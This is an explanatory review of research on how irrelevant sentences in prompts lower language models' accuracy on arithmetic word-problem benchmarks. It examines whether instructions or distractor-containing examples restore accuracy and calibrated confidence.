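# Prompting against irrelevant context in language models, and whether it restores calibrated confidence

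## How irrelevant context produces confident wrong answers

A prompt to a large language model often includes documents, instructions or an earlier conversation along with the question, and much of that text may be irrelevant. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly shown that irrelevant text can turn a right answer into a wrong one, sometimes with no sign of doubt. Users can try to prevent this through prompting alone by telling the model to ignore irrelevant material, showing it worked examples that contain some, or having it rewrite the problem without that material before it answers. A remedy that produces more right answers doesn't necessarily correct the model's confidence, so someone who reads "90% sure" still needs to know whether such answers are right about 90% of the time.

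The effect is easiest to see in arithmetic. Lucy has 65 dollars in the bank, deposits 15 and withdraws 4, so her balance is 65 + 15 − 4 = 76 dollars. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a model this problem and a longer version that adds, before the question, that the monthly rent of Lucy's mother is 10 dollars. The rent doesn't affect Lucy's balance. The model solved the short version but answered the long one with 65 + 15 − 4 − 10 = 66. It gave 66 with each of the three prompting styles they tried. In the style where the model writes a small Python program, one line subtracts the rent from the balance.

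A plausible explanation is that the model has learned that word problems rarely contain unneeded numbers, and that a sum of money mentioned after a withdrawal usually belongs in the calculation. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) offers a similar explanation for a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, with five of Sunday's kiwis smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

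Irrelevant context can lead a model to a wrong answer even when the model doesn't use the irrelevant number in its calculation. In another of Shi and colleagues' problems, Maria's 8-dollar bar of soap lasts two months, and the question is what a year's supply costs (48 dollars). The added sentence is about a neighbor who buys shampoo every 10 months. With one style of prompting, the model used the 10 and answered 960 dollars. With another, it multiplied 8 by 12 without accounting for each bar lasting two months, and answered 96 dollars.

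### Two meanings of "distractor"

Distractor context is material in the prompt that has no bearing on the correct answer but can change the model's answer. Material that seems irrelevant may not meet this definition. In one problem, Mirzadeh and colleagues ask how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins, "if we plan to donate" some of each. They count the donation as irrelevant, so o1-mini and o1-preview were marked wrong for subtracting it. But the "if" makes the donation sound like part of the question, and some careful human readers would surely subtract it too. A test with many items like this measures how models handle ambiguity as well as distraction.

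Test designers also use "distractor" for the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, and the two kinds of distractor can have opposite effects. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, gave six models 4,326 short factual questions, first with no options and then with the right answer shuffled among three plausible wrong ones. With the options, OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 35% correct to 73%, and its calibration error (defined below) fell from 0.450 to 0.037. But the options also showed the model the right answer, which irrelevant context such as Lucy's mother's rent does not do, so results about answer options say little about distractor context.

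### Three readings of confidence

Confidence is a number taken as the model's probability that its answer is correct. Researchers have three common ways of obtaining it, which can give different values for the same answer.

Token probabilities are the most direct. Before a model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every candidate. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens, each conditional on the text before it, gives the probability of the whole answer:

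P(answer | prompt) = Π P(tokenₜ | prompt, earlier tokens)

The probability a model assigns to an answer measures how expected the text is, which is not quite how likely it is to be true. "66" and "66 dollars" are the same answer, yet the model splits the probability between them. Written reasoning causes a bigger problem. Once the model has written 65 + 15 − 4 − 10, the arithmetic does come to 66, so the probability of "66" may be close to 1. The doubtful step was subtracting the rent, and the probability of the final token no longer reflects that doubt.

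Another way to measure confidence is to prompt the model for a percentage along with its answer. This works even where the provider hides token probabilities, and it at least asks about the right thing, whether the answer is correct. But the percentage is itself generated text and can shift with the wording of the request. The model also generates it with the distractor, and usually its own faulty reasoning, still in its context.

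Measuring agreement among samples avoids part of that difficulty. The researcher draws perhaps 20 answers to the same prompt, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many match. If 12 of the 20 subtract the rent, confidence in the answer 66 is 0.6, even though each of those 12 may sound certain on its own. Agreement measures consistency, so a distractor that misleads nearly every attempt in the same way will produce a nearly unanimous wrong answer, even with 20 times the computation of asking once.

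### Measuring whether confidence is right

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The simplest summary is the calibration gap:

calibration gap = mean confidence − accuracy

A positive gap is overconfidence. The gap can be zero by accident, when overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents the cancelling by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence, often a tenth wide, and averaging the absolute differences:

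ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The sum runs over the bins b. N is the total number of answers, n(b) is the number in bin b, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and in small samples chance keeps it above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model.

Low ECE does not make confidence useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% to every answer has an ECE of zero, and gives no hint which answers to distrust. Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

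AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

Here c⁺ is the confidence of a correct answer and c⁻ that of a wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The Brier score takes in both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence cᵢ and outcome yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A hypothetical example shows why one measure is not enough. A model answers the same 100 questions without a distractor, with a distractor, and with both the distractor and a remedy. Without the distractor, it gets 90 right at a constant confidence of 0.9, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero and the Brier score is 0.09. With the distractor, it gets 70 right at the same confidence, so the gap rises to 0.20 and the Brier score to 0.25. The remedy raises the number of right answers to 80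 but also raises confidence to 1.0, so the Brier score improves to 0.20 while the gap stays at 0.20. When confidence is constant, the Brier score equals the squared gap plus a × (1 − a), where a is accuracy, so all the improvement comes from the accuracy term. AUROC is 0.5 in all three conditions because confidence is constant within each.

Models can be badly overconfident even without a distractor. In Chhikara's study, GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.450 on questions with nothing added. Showing that a distractor caused overconfidence therefore requires comparing the distracted condition with the clean one.

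### GSM-IC

Most later work on the subject builds on Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context (GSM-IC), a test by Shi and colleagues. They set aside 1,000 training problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of about 8,000 school word problems, and chose 100 that at least one of their prompting techniques had solved. Sixty of these take two steps to solve, and the rest take three to seven. They then added one irrelevant sentence to each problem, just before the question.

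The sentences came from templates with blanks for a person and a number, which let Shi and colleagues vary three things independently:

- **Topic.** Each problem got four templates close to its subject and four unrelated ones, such as a sentence about somebody's shoe size.
- **Names.** The person was either a relative or neighbor of someone in the problem ("Jeanne's father") or a stranger such as Ada or Tom, with five names of each sort.
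- **Number size.** Four numbers were in range, meaning roughly within a factor of ten of the figures in the problem or its solution, and four were outside it.

Combining these gave 58,052 problems. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and did not change the answer. A sentence about a parent's income, for example, could change what a family can spend, because relatives may share money. If Kim's mother plants potatoes in a problem that ends by asking how many cherry saplings "she" has left, "she" could mean either Kim or her mother, so they replaced the pronoun with Kim's name.

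Shi and colleagues scored the results in two ways. Micro accuracy is the share of all altered problems that the model solves. Macro accuracy is the share of the 100 base problems for which the model solves every altered version. This is a very strict standard. The main experiments used a sample of 4,000 problems, about 40 versions per base problem, so a model that got each version right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 40 right only about 30% of the time. The researchers also reported normalized scores, which divide either accuracy by accuracy on the clean base problems.

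The models were OpenAI's code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, both long superseded. Chain-of-thought prompting shows the model an example solved step by step. Least-to-most prompting has the model first split the problem into smaller questions. The scores below are percentages from Shi and colleagues, measured without any remedy for irrelevant context.

| Model and prompting style | Clean | Distracted (micro) | Distracted (macro) |
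| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| code-davinci-002, chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 6.0 |
| code-davinci-002, least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 18.0 |
| code-davinci-002, Python program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 5.0 |
| code-davinci-002, step by step with no example | 44.0 | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| text-davinci-003, chain of thought | 80.0 | 68.4 | 9.0 |
| text-davinci-003, least-to-most | 81.0 | 76.3 | 5.0 |

Adding one irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy by 5 to 29 points. Some of that loss may come from how Shi and colleagues picked the problems, since they kept only those that a technique had already solved. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 95% on the chosen 100 but only about 60% on the GSM8K development problems. A few of the chosen problems will have been solved by luck, and almost any change of wording would make the model fail some of those. A control with a harmless rewording would have shown how many. Luck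 is unlikely to explain the whole of a 23-point fall, though, especially since the size of the fall depended on what the sentence was about. With chain-of-thought prompting, code-davinci-002 solved 80.7% of problems with an off-topic sentence and 63.1% with an on-topic one. Accuracy varied less with whom the sentence mentioned (76.6% with strangers, 68.3% with relatives and neighbors), and least with the size of its number (74.6% out of range, 70.2% in range).

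Shi and colleagues' most relevant result for confidence came from self-consistency, which samples several solutions to each problem and takes the majority answer. With 20 samples per problem, chain-of-thought accuracy rose from 72.4% to 88.1%, and the right answer appeared at least once for 99.7% of problems. That second figure doesn't require high accuracy, since an answer with a one-in-four chance on each attempt will appear at least once in 20 attempts about 99.7% of the time. But in more than 11% of problems, the model produced the right answer at least once and a wrong answer won the vote. Using agreement among the samples as confidence would have given the wrong answer more confidence than the right one in nearly all of those cases. How much more is unknown, because Shi and colleagues reported accuracy but not vote shares, so their results don't measure calibration. They also found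 that accuracy rose when the prompt included an instruction to ignore irrelevant information or an example containing some.

### Newer models, harder distractors

GSM-NoOp, a 2024 dataset by Mirzadeh and colleagues and the source of the kiwi problem, adds irrelevant clauses that are harder to dismiss because they look as though they belong in the calculation. GPT-4o scored 94.9% on comparable problems without the clauses and 63.1% with them. o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 92.7% and 77.4%. Ambiguity in some items probably explains part of the drop, but it hardly explains the errors on the kiwi problem.

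By 2025, models could largely handle the original kind of distractor. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 the hardest GSM-IC problems, those with on-topic sentences, overlapping names and in-range numbers. All three models kept high accuracy however long they reasoned, so testing such models on GSM-IC today would produce few errors to study.

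Models still made errors when distractors were more numerous or better disguised. Gema and colleagues asked simple counting questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. Between the statement and the question they inserted up to five distractors, such as claims about probabilities or snippets of Python code. With mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it did little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With Python distractors, it fell to about 80%. DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five mathematical distractors fell from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest, while OpenAI's o3 stayed above 95% with mathematical distractors. Distractors from a remote subject, such as philosophy, barely affected accuracy.

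Gema and colleagues saw this in the written reasoning, where models picked up the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the details. The DeepSeek figures need some caution because they come from sorting a model's own responses by length, and confusion may make a model write more. The Claude result is better evidence that longer reasoning itself does harm, since Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget in that experiment.

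GSM-IC adds only one irrelevant sentence to each problem, so it cannot show what happens as the number of distractors grows. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that can, Grade School Math with Distracting Context (GSM-DC). Each problem begins as a graph in which the nodes are quantities and the arrows show which quantity depends on which. A program picks out the path that leads to the answer, then attaches a chosen number of other nodes that the path doesn't depend on. Templates turn the graph into sentences. An easy problem might say that a campus has 3 supermarkets of one brand and a science park has one more than that of another brand, then ask how many of the second brand the science park has. A hard version surrounds those two statements with a dozen or more about other shops. Because the program has the correct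 path, it can check every step of a solution as well as the final answer.

Yang and colleagues report three scores. Step accuracy requires every equation in the solution to be correct and to use only quantities already defined. Path accuracy measures whether the model used the necessary quantities and no extraneous ones, regardless of its arithmetic. Answer accuracy measures only whether the final number is correct. They tested six models on problems of two to five steps with one to fifteen distractors, using 100 problems per combination. On five-step problems, step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen for xAI's Grok-3-Beta, and from 26% to 2% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

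These numbers measure step accuracy, so they do not mean that GPT-4.1 got 98% of the answers wrong. Answer accuracy also declined, but Yang and colleagues describe it as staying relatively high, which they attribute to the fixed solution format that the models learned from five examples in the prompt. Lucky guesses may also have helped, because the test does its arithmetic modulo 5, keeping only the remainder after division by 5. That leaves five possible answers, so a blind guess is right a fifth of the time. Calibration should be judged against the accuracy of whatever the confidence refers to. If a model is 90% sure of its final answer, that figure does not cover every line of its working, and comparing it with step accuracy would make almost any model look wildly overconfident.

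Yang and colleagues also fit a curve in which the error rate grows as a power of the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, the exponent is about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step ones. The larger exponent does not fit the scores they quote, in which step errors rise from 57% with one distractor to 81% with fifteen. That rise implies an exponent nearer 0.13. More distractors probably do cause more errors, but the precise power law seems unreliable.

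Outside arithmetic, the losses can be large. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark, NoisyBench, from eleven existing datasets that cover document search, reasoning, alignment and the use of software tools. It tests models on each dataset without a distractor, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a "hard negative", a passage that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 without distractors, 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with random chats and 48.0 with hard negatives. These averages are harmonic means, which a few very low scores pull down sharply, and results vary widely between datasets. With hard negatives, Gemini lost less than five points on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, but fell from 87.3 to 37.4 on Musique, which requires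 combining facts from several documents. A passage written to resemble a search question may look like rival evidence, which would be a different failing from the one in the example of Lucy's mother's rent.

Lee and colleagues measured uncertainty by adding between zero and ten hard negatives to each question and computing the entropy of the model's token probabilities, −Σ p log p over the ten most likely candidates at each position. Entropy is higher when the probability is spread across several candidates. It rose steadily as they added more hard negatives, so the models became less sure of what they were writing. However, accuracy also falls under distraction, and a model whose confidence drops by 10 points while its accuracy drops by 40 is more overconfident than before. Entropy cannot show whether this happened, because it is not a probability of being correct and so cannot be compared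 directly with accuracy.

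## Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information

The simplest remedy for distractor context is a sentence in the prompt telling the model it may ignore irrelevant information. Shi and colleagues put their instructions at the top of the prompt, before the worked example and the problem to solve. They asked the model to solve grade school math problems, then added, "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." The request to solve math problems made no significant difference on its own, so any benefit came from the added sentence.

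The worked example was a short problem about apples with nothing irrelevant in it. The table below shows the percentage of GSM-IC problems that the models solved without and with the instruction. The distractor lowered micro accuracy, and the last column shows the share of that loss that the instruction restored.

| Model and prompting style | Micro accuracy | Macro accuracy | Share of loss restored |
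| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| code-davinci-002, chain of thought | 72.4 → 77.8 | 6 → 15 | 24% |
| code-davinci-002, least-to-most | 77.5 → 80.6 | 18 → 25 | 19% |
| code-davinci-002, Python program | 54.4 → 56.7 | 5 → 6 | 8% |
| code-davinci-002, step by step with no example | 29.0 → 30.5 | 1 → 1 | 10% |
| text-davinci-003, chain of thought | 68.4 → 71.3 | 9 → 12 | 25% |
| text-davinci-003, least-to-most | 76.3 → 76.7 | 5 → 5 | 9% |

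Micro accuracy rose in all six rows, but the instruction restored at most a quarter of the accuracy lost to the distractor. With chain-of-thought prompting, code-davinci-002 regained 5.4 of the 22.6 points it had lost. Taking the majority answer among 20 samples, with no instruction, regained 15.7 points.

Gains of one or two points may be chance, because the 4,000 test problems are variations on 100 base problems and so carry less information than 4,000 separate problems would. The macro scores also look more dramatic than they are, because one wrong answer on any version fails the whole base problem. The rise from 6 to 15 could reflect as few as nine additional right answers.

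The benefit also depended on the rest of the prompt. When Shi and colleagues replaced the single worked example with four, some of them longer, the instruction added 1.2 points instead of more than 5. They suspect the longer prompt led the model to follow its examples too closely. The instruction was also farther from the problem, which may have weakened its effect.

The researchers also tried the instruction on questions about football reports from DROP, a reading test whose passages naturally contain many details that a given question doesn't need. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 points across the two models and two prompting styles. There are no versions of these reports without the irrelevant details to compare against, so it isn't clear how many of the original errors came from distraction.

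### The argument for the instruction

The case for expecting the instruction to work has four premises:

1. The model can tell which material is irrelevant.
2. Without an instruction, it fails to leave that material out of its solution.
3. The instruction makes it apply its judgment of relevance.
4. Once the model has judged something irrelevant, its answer no longer depends on it.

Telling a model to ignore irrelevant information does not help if it already does so, and may cause it to discard relevant information if it judges relevance badly.

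*Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) contains the best direct test of whether a model can recognize a distractor. Jiang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models largely disregarded the irrelevant sentences in GSM-IC, so they wrote more misleading ones and added them to 500 problems from GSM8K. Their counts imply about 2,000 altered problems, with each original altered once using each of four sentence templates. In one problem, Enrique sells 6 shirts, and in the added sentence, he believes that selling an average of 7 a day would maximize profit. Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether each problem contained irrelevant information and, if so, what it was. The model identified the right sentence 73% to 75% of the time.

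That figure probably overstates how well the model judges relevance while solving a problem. The question implies that the problem may contain a distractor, and every problem in this dataset did. The prompt also included examples of distractors.

A model can misjudge what is relevant when a distractor looks like the point of the question. Gema and colleagues described a room of n people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is one, but models recognized the birthday paradox, a probability puzzle, and tried to solve that instead. Telling the model it may ignore irrelevant information would probably not help here, because the model treats the probability as the subject of the question.

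Longer reasoning can make a model worse at judging which information is relevant. In another of their tests, Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from data about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. With little or no reasoning, the model relied mostly on study hours, but with longer reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which were much less useful.

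Whether models ignore distractors without being told to depends on the model and the test. Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 did well on the hardest GSM-IC problems without such an instruction, so adding one could improve their results only a little. Models are more likely to fail without one on GSM-DC, which has up to fifteen distractors per problem. Yang and colleagues gave the models five worked examples and a background section that set out relevant dependencies between the quantities. Path accuracy still fell as distractors were added, so even this fairly detailed guidance did not keep them out.

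Evidence is mixed on whether the instruction makes a model apply its judgment. Shi and colleagues' results support the idea, but Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, found that a similar instruction did not consistently improve the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat on GSM-IC.

Even when the instruction raises accuracy, the model may be no better at judging relevance. If it has learned that school problems rarely contain unneeded numbers, the instruction may only correct that expectation. The model would then be more likely to discard any sentence, including one it needs.

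### Recognizing a distractor and using it anyway

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether recognizing a distractor keeps a model from being misled by it. They collected the problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo solved in their original form but got wrong once the irrelevant sentence was added. With chain-of-thought prompting, there were 538 such problems, and the model had correctly identified the distractor in 378 (70%). When it answered without writing out its reasoning, it had done so in 232 of 304 (76%).

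They conclude that the model can identify irrelevant information but is poor at excluding it. More precisely, recognizing the distractor made little difference to whether it caused an error, since the 70% and 76% are close to the 73% to 75% for the dataset as a whole. If the dataset has 2,000 problems, the added sentence turned a right answer into a wrong one under chain-of-thought prompting in about 26% of the problems where the model could identify it and about 30% of those where it could not.

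Some of these errors were probably due to chance. Overall accuracy fell by 22.6 points, or about 452 problems, but 538 went from right to wrong, so about 86 must have gone from wrong to right. It isn't obvious how adding an irrelevant sentence could correct an answer. If those changes were due to chance, a similar number of problems may have gone from right to wrong by chance too.

A more serious limitation is that the model identified distractors in one prompt and solved the problems in another. It may never have assessed relevance while solving them, in which case the experiment shows only that the model doesn't use an ability it has. An instruction could still help it use that ability. A stronger test would have the model identify distractors and solve the problem in the same context.

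Weston and Sukhbaatar come closer to this with factual questions to which a user has added an opinion, such as a guess at the answer. LLaMA-2-70B-chat first rewrote each question without the opinion. It was right 80.3% of the time when it answered from the rewrite alone, but 74.5% when the prompt also included the original text, so the opinion still influenced some answers. A user's guess is not quite distractor context, since it is at least weak evidence about the answer. But the result suggests that text can affect an answer even when the prompt also includes a version with that text removed.

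Something similar happened within single responses to Gema and colleagues' counting questions, when models considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractors. Lee and colleagues studied attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when generating the next token. On the same kind of question, a small reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen family gave much more attention to the distractors when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is a correlation, and a model may also attend to a sentence to reject it. But an instruction to ignore a sentence leaves it in the context, where it can still affect every later token.

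Training can help models use their judgments of relevance when they answer. Lee and colleagues rewarded models for copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked part of their reasoning. Average scores rose for all three models they trained and all three kinds of distractor, so the weak results from prompting evidently don't reflect a fixed limit in the models.

### Discarding a fact the model needs

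An instruction that makes a model readier to discard material can cause a new kind of error. A simple model shows how the benefit and the harm combine. Let s be the chance of solving the problem from the right facts, d the chance of leaving out the distractor, w the chance of wrongly discarding any one needed fact, and k the number of needed facts. If these are independent,

accuracy = s × d × (1 − w)ᵏ

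Suppose s is 1, the problem requires four facts, and the instruction raises d from 0.75 to 0.85. If the instruction also makes the model discard 1% of needed facts, accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.82. If the model discards 5% of them, accuracy falls to 0.69. A clean prompt has no distractor to leave out, so discarding 5% of needed facts would lose nearly a fifth of the right answers with no benefit.

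Shi and colleagues found no such harm. They ran code-davinci-002 on GSM8K problems with nothing added and on SVAMP, another collection of school word problems. On GSM8K, the instruction changed accuracy by −1.5 points with chain-of-thought prompting, +0.5 with least-to-most and +1.3 with Python programs. On SVAMP, the changes were +1.1, −0.3 and +0.5. These differences are small and go in both directions, so they look like chance. The model probably almost never discarded relevant information in short problems where nearly every sentence matters.

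Jiang and colleagues' results were much worse. They added the instruction to four prompting styles on their more misleading problems, using two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of which ("16k") accepts longer prompts. The table shows the percentage of problems solved without and with the instruction.

| Prompting style | GPT-3.5 Turbo 16k | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer without reasoning | 18.5 → 13.8 | 14.9 → 11.6 |
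| Chain of thought | 55.2 → 43.6 | 50.2 → 48.4 |
| Step by step with no example | 52.4 → 45.8 | 52.0 → 58.9 |
| Least-to-most | 56.7 → 52.4 | 56.8 → 55.2 |

Accuracy fell in seven of the eight cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model told to ignore irrelevant information without first analyzing the problem also discarded relevant facts, because the irrelevant sentences were close to the problem's subject. This is plausible and would explain why the instruction helped on GSM-IC, where irrelevant facts, such as someone's shoe size, are easy to tell from needed ones. But they did not check the solutions for missing facts or report results for the instruction on the original problems.

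The size of the largest fall also makes the explanation harder to accept. For wrongly discarded facts alone to lower accuracy from 55.2% to 43.6%, the model would have to discard a needed fact in at least a fifth of the problems it had been solving. In a separate test, where the model examined each clause before naming the irrelevant one, it wrongly named relevant material in only 2.2% of problems. Analyzing each clause may have prevented most mistakes, as Jiang and colleagues' explanation would predict, but an increase from 2% to more than 20% is still a big effect for one sentence of instruction.

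The two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo also responded differently. With step-by-step prompting and no example, one lost 6.6 points and the other gained 6.9. With chain-of-thought prompting, one lost 11.6 points and the other lost 1.8. Such large differences between closely related models suggest that the effect is unstable and that something other than the difficulty of judging relevance contributes to it. The prompts, unlike Shi and colleagues', also contained ten worked examples, most of them with distractors. Telling a model that it can ignore irrelevant sentences may help less when it has just seen six of them, though that would better explain why the instruction didn't help than why it did harm.

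How much performance a model loses on clean prompts when told to ignore irrelevant information probably depends on how obviously relevant the needed facts are. In a short arithmetic problem, almost every number belongs in the calculation. In a contract or a medical history, the deciding fact may be a brief exception that is far from the main discussion and looks much like the text around it. Shi and colleagues' results on clean prompts give little reason to expect the instruction to be harmless in such cases.

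### Reasoning models

The most relevant recent experiments on reasoning models tested prompts related to, but not the same as, an instruction to ignore irrelevant information. Lee and colleagues tried Corpus-in-Context prompting, a format meant to help a model find and use information in a large body of text within its prompt. They tested it on three open models with random documents, random chat histories and hard negatives (passages written to resemble the question). Of the nine average scores, four fell and five rose, but four of the five rises were under one point.

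The exception was a small distilled version of DeepSeek R1, whose harmonic mean score with hard negatives rose from 6.3 to 14.4. Nearly all of that rise comes from one retail tool-use test, where its score went from 0.8 to 3.5, because scores near zero have the most effect on a harmonic mean.

Lee and colleagues also tried improving the same prompt automatically with GEPA, a method that repeatedly revises a prompt after a second model, in this case Google's Gemini 3, has reviewed the results. GEPA brought only limited gains, as did two methods that build up notes from earlier problems. GEPA could have added an instruction to ignore irrelevant material, so its results suggest that better wording alone would not achieve much on these tests. Lee and colleagues report that such methods often removed only part of the irrelevant material and sometimes discarded information the task required.

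An instruction to ignore irrelevant information may add little to a reasoning model because the model already checks relevance on its own. As distractors became more similar to the question, the models Lee and colleagues tested reasoned for longer and were right less often. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning. Lee and colleagues infer that the models were checking whether the similar passages mattered and mistaking some of them for useful information. If they are right, these models lack accuracy in judging relevance, which permission to ignore irrelevant material doesn't improve.

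Gema and colleagues tested another kind of permission by giving models a reasoning budget and telling them they did not need to use all of it. On the counting questions with several distractors, Claude models still became less accurate as they reasoned longer, although Claude Opus 4 lost less accuracy with Python distractors than when told to use the whole budget. The permission did not mention irrelevant material, but the result shows that a permissive sentence can leave the tendency to dwell on distractors largely intact. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

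### What the instruction could do to confidence

Shi, Jiang, Weston and their colleagues measured the instruction's effect on accuracy but not on confidence. Lee and colleagues measured entropy, but with no remedy applied. The effects described below are therefore inferences from how each measure of confidence works.

The instruction could leave confidence unchanged. This is likely when confidence is the token probability of a final answer given after written reasoning, which is close to 1 whether or not Lucy's sum includes her mother's rent. The calibration gap then changes only when accuracy does. Suppose code-davinci-002 had a constant confidence of 0.95, equal to its clean accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting. The distractor would create a calibration gap of 0.226, and the instruction would reduce it to 0.172. On Jiang and colleagues' problems, where the instruction lowered accuracy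 by up to 11.6 points, constant confidence would increase overconfidence by up to 11.6 points.

Agreement among samples could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on the question. Suppose the samples that ignore the distractor all give the right answer and the rest all give the same wrong answer. Imagine that the instruction makes another 20% of the samples ignore the distractor on each of three questions:

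- On a question where 10% of samples were right, 30% are now right. The majority answer is still wrong, but confidence in it falls from 0.9 to 0.7.
- On a question where 40% were right, 60% are now right. The majority answer changes from wrong to right, and confidence stays at 0.6.
- On a question where 70% were right, 90% are now right. The majority answer was already right, and confidence in it rises from 0.7 to 0.9.

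Mean confidence across the three questions is 0.73 both before and after the instruction is added. Accuracy doubles from one in three to two in three, so the calibration gap falls from 0.40 to 0.07. But AUROC is 0.5 in both conditions, because the right answer has the higher confidence in only one of the two possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The instruction nearly removes the overconfidence, but confidence is no more useful for telling which answer is wrong. If an instruction made the model discard needed facts and so shifted samples the other way, it would widen the gap.

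The instruction's effect on the percentage a model states is the hardest to predict. Warning the model that the problem may contain irrelevant information could make it more cautious and lower its stated confidence, even on clean problems. The warning could also lead the model to write that it has found the irrelevant sentence and set it aside, and that remark would probably raise the percentage it generates afterwards. The increase would be justified if the sentence really was irrelevant, but if the model had set aside Lucy's deposit, it would be more confident in a wrong answer. Testing the instruction on clean prompts would help separate these effects, since a fall in stated confidence with no change in accuracy would show that the warning itself was responsible.

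## Showing the model examples that contain distractors

A user can show a model a solved problem whose solution ignores irrelevant information, instead of telling the model to ignore it. This is a form of few-shot prompting, which places solved problems, usually between one and a few dozen, before the one the model has to answer. The model continues the text without any change to its weights, and after several solutions in the same style, the most likely continuation is another solution in that style. Researchers call this in-context learning.

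Shi and colleagues used a short worked example with GSM-IC. Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many apples they have together. In the solution, Anna has 2 + 5 = 7 apples, so together they have 5 + 7 = 12. The version with a distractor adds "Liz has 4 peaches" just before the question but keeps the same solution.

The altered example shows a solution that ignores a detail, but it doesn't explain why. The peaches might not count because they aren't apples, because Liz is a third person, because the sentence comes right before the question, or because the answer doesn't depend on them. A model could learn any of these rules, but only the last one works in general.

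### Results on GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp

Accuracy on GSM-IC rose modestly when Shi and colleagues replaced the ordinary example in the prompt with one containing a distractor. With chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting, keeping the ordinary example and adding an instruction to ignore irrelevant information worked as well or better. That instruction restored at most a quarter of the accuracy lost to distractors, so the altered example can't have restored much more.

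The altered example did not lower accuracy on clean problems from GSM8K and SVAMP. This rules out one bad rule the model might have learned, which is to skip the last sentence before the question. In a clean problem, that sentence usually contains a number the solution needs, so a model that skipped it would have done much worse. Testing on GSM-IC alone could not have ruled this out, because its distractor always comes just before the question, as Liz's peaches do in the altered example.

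The choice of examples can make a larger difference. *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions* (2024) describes a method that scores problems by how confusing they are and uses the most confusing ones, with their solutions, as examples. On 1,000 two-step GSM-IC problems, this gave 92.7% accuracy, against 84.3% for a standard prompt built from complex problems. On 1,000 longer problems, the figures were 89.5% and 83.0%. Neither prompt included an instruction to ignore anything. However, the two sets of examples probably differed in more than their irrelevant details, so the distractors may not explain all of the improvement.

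Examples helped much less on GSM-NoOp, where the irrelevant clauses look as though they belong in the calculation. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried two prompts, each with eight examples:

- **The same problem without the clause.** For the kiwi problem, this would mean eight solved versions with different numbers and nothing about small kiwis, followed by the version that mentions them. The model could get the right answer by copying the steps. Most models' accuracy nevertheless stayed within its normal variation, although some models that were weaker on ordinary problems did much better.
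- **Different problems with irrelevant clauses.** Each solution leaves its own clause out, as in the example with Liz's peaches. Meta's Llama3-8B did no better than before, and Microsoft's Phi-3 did slightly worse.

Only the prompt with irrelevant clauses in its examples tests the remedy. The other prompt might even encourage the error, because its eight versions of the question don't mention the size of the kiwis, which makes a remark about five small ones look like the point of the new version.

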